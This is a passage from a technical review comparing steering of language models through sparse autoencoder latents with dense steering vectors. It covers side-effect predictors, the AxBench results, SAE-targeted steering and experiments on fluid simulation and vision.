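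Duan pools the three kinds of context in his main results. Separate results for each kind would show whether the same addition does less damage where a latent is already active, as the argument for the active-only rule assumes. He may have the data, because an appendix table includes outcomes for the most active contexts alone. But the table gives only isolated correlations for those contexts and doesn't compare active contexts with inactive ones.

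### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan mainly asked whether one can predict which latents will steer cleanly. One candidate predictor is decoder crowding, the average absolute cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours. A crowded direction overlaps with many others, so adding it should disturb more of them. Another is the direct effect on the logits, the length of the vector produced by multiplying the decoder direction by the model's output matrix. Duan also used the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, how often latents are active and which ones are active together.

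The table gives rank correlations between predictors and measured side effects. The combined prediction uses every predictor except the strength of a latent's activations. Duan tested it on latents he had not used to fit it.

| Model | Strongest single predictor | Combined prediction of later latents changed | Combined prediction of signed stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Decoder crowding, 0.47 with later latents changed | 0.56 | 0.55 |
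| Pythia 70M | Direct effect on logits, 0.39 with later latents changed | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Encoder length, 0.35 with signed stability | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on logits, 0.46 with later latents changed | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Predictions based only on how often a latent is active were much worse in all four models. But no predictor was best in every model, so a rule such as "avoid crowded latents" may not hold in a new one. In Llama, part of the correlation probably comes from the size of the edit. Decoder directions in that SAE differ in length, so adding 1.0 times a longer one moves the activation further and tends to change more later latents.

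As a practical test, Duan ranked unseen latents by their predicted stability and collateral spread, then steered the best and worst in new contexts. Each group had 25 to 32 latents.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
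| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions worked on both measures in GPT-2 and on only one in each of the other models. Even in GPT-2, the difference in collateral spread is not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. The most useful result is for Llama, where the latents predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less collateral change and moved the logits as far as the others. But when Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE four times as wide, the same predictors no longer separated the groups significantly on either measure.

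In Gemma, the edit may have been too small to measure well. The average change in the logits was nearly the same for all groups, with a length of about 34. That is about 0.07 per logit across some 256,000 logits, which is close to the size of rounding errors if the model ran in 16-bit precision. Rounding errors would also explain the low stability.

The same addition can also be a stronger edit for one latent than for another. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used decoder crowding to predict how much steering a latent needs for a fixed effect, and found rank correlations of up to 0.55 in magnitude. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted whether a latent would respond, but not how much steering the responsive ones needed.

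Duan's predictions may be least reliable at the strengths people use in practice. When he doubled the addition in GPT-2 to 2.0, the latents he had predicted would be clean remained more stable but no longer caused significantly less collateral change. Most of the clamps in the unlearning and refusal experiments move the activation much further than that.

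## How latent edits compare with dense steering vectors

The usual argument for steering with a latent instead of a dense vector is that the latent is cleaner. A dense vector is the difference between two averages, so it picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If the polite replies are also longer than the rude ones, the vector for politeness contains some length as well. Adding prompts averages out chance differences, but if politeness and length are correlated in the data, the length component stays. A decoder direction doesn't depend on these prompts, because the SAE learned it from other text.

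One argument against latent edits is that a single latent may capture only part of a concept. Suppose the best latent for politeness has a decoder direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the politeness direction. Moving the activation by 8 along the politeness direction then requires moving it by 13.3 along the decoder direction, which also shifts it by 10.7 at right angles to politeness. With a noisy dense vector whose cosine is 0.8, the required move is only 10, and the shift at right angles is 6. Despite its noise, the dense vector would cause less unrelated change than the latent.

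Nobody knows the true direction of politeness, so researchers have to steer with both the latent's direction and the dense vector, then score the results. In all the language experiments below, they steered without checking whether the latent was active. The scores therefore help in choosing a direction, but not in deciding whether to restrict edits to active latents.

### Why an SAE cannot take a dense vector apart

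Encoding a dense steering vector with an SAE gives misleading results about which latents the vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE. For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no concept.

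| Latent | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

These four were among the five strongest latents for both vectors. The encoder computes W_enc v + b_enc, which for a zero vector is just the bias b_enc. A steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the bias dominates its encoder output too.

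On ordinary text, the bias does something useful. Activations contain a component that is present whatever the text is about, and for latent 4888 this component makes w · x strongly negative. A large positive bias cancels it, which keeps the latent's pre-activation near zero. In the difference between two activations, however, the common component has already cancelled:

(w · x⁺ + b) − (w · x⁻ + b) = w · (x⁺ − x⁻) = w · v.

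Encoding the steering vector v adds a bias that the correct result doesn't contain. Scaling v up to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help, because scaling doesn't restore the component v is missing.

The code also cannot express negative amounts, which a difference between activations usually contains. Of the latents that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The SAE gives these a value of zero, so its description of the vector omits any latent that the vector lowers. Chance differences would also produce a figure of about half, so the 51.2% doesn't show how much of the steering comes from lowering latents.

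Worse, a different latent can appear in place of the relevant one. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector has a negative component along its direction. Because that direction has a cosine of −0.82 with latent 3517's, the SAE's decomposition of the vector includes latent 3517, even though it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

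Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors lost much of their effect after an SAE reconstructed them, for example on English-to-Spanish translation. By their explanation, such failures are weak evidence against the latents themselves, because the encoder was given an input it was never trained for. They suggest encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting the codes, as SAS later did to build its vectors. The drawback is that each pair then contributes two reconstruction errors.

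### The ranking in AxBench

The largest direct comparison is AxBench, the benchmark on which Wu and colleagues also compared adding with clamping. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the methods that need examples received 72 texts that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that don't. To steer with a latent, the researchers added its decoder direction at every token, whether or not the latent was active. They chose the steering strength for each concept using five instructions and scored it on five others.

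The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Steering scores use the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes an edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
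| LoRA (fine-tunes small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

DiffMean beat the latents, but nearly all of its lead came from the earlier layer of each model. In the 9B model, DiffMean scored 0.322 and the latents 0.191 at layer 20, while at layer 31 the scores were 0.158 and 0.140. DiffMean won 59% of the comparisons on individual concepts, counting each tie as half a win.

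The dense methods differ from one another far more than DiffMean differs from the latents. ReFT-r1, the probe and the vector trained only to steer each use a single dense direction, yet their steering scores range from 0.026 to 0.543. The method of finding the direction seems to matter more than whether it comes from an SAE. How well a method detects concepts also doesn't predict how well it steers. The probe detects concepts about as well as DiffMean but steers less than half as well, and choosing latents with the labelled texts greatly improved detection without improving steering.

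Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept has a latent that supposedly represents it. This should favor the SAE, but a wrong description puts only the SAE at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini writes DiffMean's training texts from the description, so DiffMean learns the concept as described, while the latent represents something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to be about individual words and that they explain at least part of the poor scores.

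### What changed in the 2026 result

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to replace these descriptions with better ones. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users label their questions with tags such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent was active and predicted the tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored each pair with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the latent picks out most posts with the tag and few without it. After dropping rare tags and latents with almost no direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs.

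As mentioned earlier, these pairs scored close to LoRA on several of the forums, though prompting still did better. The experiment differed from the older one in several ways at once, so it isn't immediately clear which differences mattered.

The editing method probably explains little. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, labelled by their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the scores stayed roughly as low as in AxBench. They seem to have clamped these latents the same way as their own. If so, neither clamping nor a more careful search for the strength was enough to raise the scores. Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen believe they used one for all latents. The SAE's L0 mattered little, and leaving out the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference.

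Easier concepts account for some of the improvement. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags too, presumably because "baseball" is a clearer instruction than many automatic descriptions. But easier concepts can't explain all of it, because the gap between latents and prompting nearly closed on the rating for whether the concept appears. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both were tested with their Neuronpedia descriptions. The procedure seems to find latents that steer well as well as name them better.

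Labelled data helped here but not in AxBench, probably because the two studies chose concepts differently. AxBench fixes the concept in advance and has to use the best-matching latent, however poor the match. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of latents and tags and kept only the best. Their result is evidence about whether good steering latents exist, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may still find that no latent fits it.

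The comparison also doesn't settle whether latents beat dense vectors. The LoRA and DiffMean scores come from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run DiffMean on the Stack Exchange tags. A dense vector for "baseball" might have improved as much as the latent did. But the scores for latents may be somewhat too low, because the judge made mistakes. When the model was steered with a latent for Spain and wrote its code comments in Spanish, the judge gave it a zero for the concept.

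Fairly crude steering can also score well. When steered with a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products. They clamped the latent on every token, so the improvement did not come from the active-only rule. They did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with the available SAEs.

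### A mean difference and a single latent on the same tasks

Xie (2025) ran both methods on the same tasks in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*. For maths problems, his dense vector was the average difference between the model's activations on a question alone and on the same question after worked examples. To find a latent to edit, he listed those most active at the last token of each prompt and removed the ones that also appeared without the examples. This excluded latents for features such as punctuation, which were strongly active with or without the examples.

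Adding the latent's direction at a constant strength worked badly. A high strength made Gemma 2 2B write "Since Since Since", and a low one had too little effect. Xie therefore reduced the strength with every generated token:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k,

where t is 0 for the first token. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 400 on the first token, 79 on the second and 25 on the third, and it falls below 1 on the eighth. After each addition, he rescaled the activation to its original length. The rule depends only on a token's position. It therefore isn't a gate on activity, and the latent may well be silent on the tokens that receive the largest edits.

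The table shows accuracy on two sets of school maths problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 39.7% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Mean difference | 13.0% | 42.2% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| The word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4% | 42.3% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
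| Single latent | 18.9% | 43.5% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| The word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 48.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Over these and two other datasets, the latent beat the mean difference in seven of eight combinations. But Xie noticed that each method worked much like supplying a single opening word. The mean difference made the smaller model begin its answers with "If" and the larger one with "First", and supplying these words instead gave similar accuracy. The latent's accuracy was within one percentage point of that from supplying "Since" or "to" in seven of eight combinations. So the experiment mostly compares opening words, and "Since" is a better one than "If". The best exponent k also differed between datasets (3 for GSM8K and 4 for SVAMP in the larger model), so some of the latent's lead may come from tuning.

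Xie's formatting tests are more informative about whether one latent captures a whole concept. He steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to follow a format that the prompt did not mention. As before, he used no gate, but this time he kept the steering strength constant.

| Required format | Mean difference | Best single latent | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6% | 43.9% | – |
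| All lowercase | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| All uppercase | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |

The JSON results fit the counterargument well. Three latents with descriptions related to JSON reached 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% on their own. The mean difference presumably contains all three, along with whatever else valid JSON requires. Xie did not try the three latents together, which would have tested this explanation.

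For requests to include or avoid particular words, the method found no usable latent, because nearly the same latents were active with and without the request. Each request names a different word, so no single latent could represent them all. In tests on answering in ten languages, latent edits and dense steering vectors did about equally well.

The uppercase result is the clearest case of a latent outperforming a dense vector, but it doesn't support the idea that latents are easier to understand. That latent's description was about rules and conditions in user agreements, which may often contain passages in capitals. One of the lowercase latents had a description about audio. Xie found these latents by comparing activations, much as one finds a dense vector. Someone searching the descriptions for "uppercase" would have missed the best one.

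### Dense vectors built with the help of latents

An SAE can also improve a dense vector instead of replacing it. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) claims that random variation in the examples adds noise to vectors from linear probes and mean differences. The method uses an SAE to isolate the concept-related part of the representations by keeping a limited number of top-ranked latents. The result is an ordinary steering vector, applied at every token.

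The paper reports a significantly higher steering success rate than the baseline methods achieve. But the filter can remove only some kinds of noise. It should discard latents that differ between the two sets of examples by chance, but if all the polite examples are long, a latent for length will separate the sets as well as one for politeness does, and it will pass the filter. The filter can also remove real signal when a concept is spread thinly over many latents or lies partly in the reconstruction error.

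Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use the SAE only to measure what steering does. They generated text with Gemma 2 2B, with and without a steering vector at layer 12. Then they passed both sets of text through the model without steering and compared the average latent values. This measures how steering changed the writing, whereas Morise's method predicts a vector's effect on the latent values from the encoder's weights.

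In these measurements, a latent's effect can be very different from its description. One latent is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, and the latent was not among the ten with the largest increases. Adding the direction of another latent, which is active on "say", raised the activation of one for "hello". Both seem to be input latents in the sense of Arad and colleagues, like the one for "primary".

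To find vectors with a chosen effect, Chalnev and colleagues repeated the measurement for 50,000 directions and fitted a linear map,

predicted change in latents = vM + b.

The column M_j is the direction that raises latent j the most per unit of length. The vector b contains changes that the map predicts for any steering vector, whatever its direction. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), combines the two:

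s = M_j / |M_j| − Mb / |Mb|,

and then scales s to length one. The second term points away from the direction that would produce the general changes in b. The result is a dense vector that need not resemble the latent's own decoder direction.

The test was to make the base model write about one of nine topics, starting from the words "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated the text on topic and coherence, and the final score was the product of the two ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. All three methods added a fixed vector at every token.

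| Method | Average of nine topics | London | Wedding | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.217 | 0.048 | 0.177 | 0.349 |
| Decoder direction of one latent | 0.129 | 0.006 | 0.263 | 0.090 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.538 | 0.543 | 0.330 |

As in AxBench, the mean difference did better than a single latent on average, and SAE-TS had the highest score on seven of the nine topics. The London topic accounts for some of SAE-TS's lead, but without it the averages are still 0.34 for SAE-TS, 0.24 for the mean difference and 0.14 for the latent. Results on Gemma 2 9B were broadly similar, though the mean difference sometimes scored highest.

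It is less certain that SAE-TS did better because it aimed at the right latent. At low strengths, only SAE-TS raised coherence above that of the unsteered model, from 0.64 to about 0.71. The term it subtracts may improve text on any topic. Subtracting the same term from the mean difference would show how much of the advantage comes from it. SAE-TS also needs a latent for the target concept, so it can't help when the SAE has none or has split the concept across several.

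### Fluid simulation and vision

Two comparisons outside language favor sparse codes, but they use different edits and dense alternatives from those above. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, worked with a neural network that simulates flow around a cylinder. Such networks can predict the right vortices at the wrong time. The researchers tried to shift the simulated flow by eight frames, about a third of a cycle, without retraining the network.

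Hu and colleagues looked for pairs of latents that oscillate at the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated the two values into each other. This moves the oscillation forwards or backwards in time without changing its size. The procedure removed 26.1% of the squared error when applied to SAE latents, 16.0% when applied to principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and 4.1% when applied to the network's raw coordinates. They chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final scores, and the SAE offered 1,024 latents to pair up compared with 128 raw coordinates, so part of the SAE's advantage may come from having more pairs to choose from.

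Neither the rotation nor the usual edits to single latents used a gate, and the usual edits failed. Adding a constant had no effect, scaling more than doubled the error, and clamping made it almost six times as large. The clamping result is unsurprising, because a latent held at one value can no longer oscillate.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the active-only rule. The experiment used DINOv3, a vision model that divides an image into patches and keeps one summary vector for the whole image, and tried to raise one latent of the summary vector by editing the patches. The dense method moves each patch along the gradient, the direction in which that latent rises fastest. The sparse method keeps only the parts of the gradient that lie along the decoder directions of selected patch latents. Both methods edit the same patches and move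 them by the same total amount.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect of edits on 128 target latents in photographs of birds by turning the edited patches back into a picture and encoding it again. Dense steering ruined the picture once the edit exceeded about 1% of the combined length of the patch vectors. With the sparse method, the target kept rising until the edit reached about 20%. The sparse edit also changed other summary latents less, relative to the target, than dense steering did when it combined at least 32 patch latents. With only a few, it was less selective, so a single patch latent was rarely enough to control the target.

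The dense method here was a gradient, which is reliable only for very small changes. A mean difference between pictures with and without the property might have worked for stronger edits, but the experiment didn't include one.

The sparse edit is only partly gated by latent activity. The method chooses a patch latent only if it is active somewhere in the selected patches, but then weights the latent's direction on each patch by the gradient, regardless of how active the latent is there. It can therefore add the direction to patches where the latent is inactive. Setting the weights on those patches to zero and repeating the experiment at the same total strength would test the active-only rule directly.
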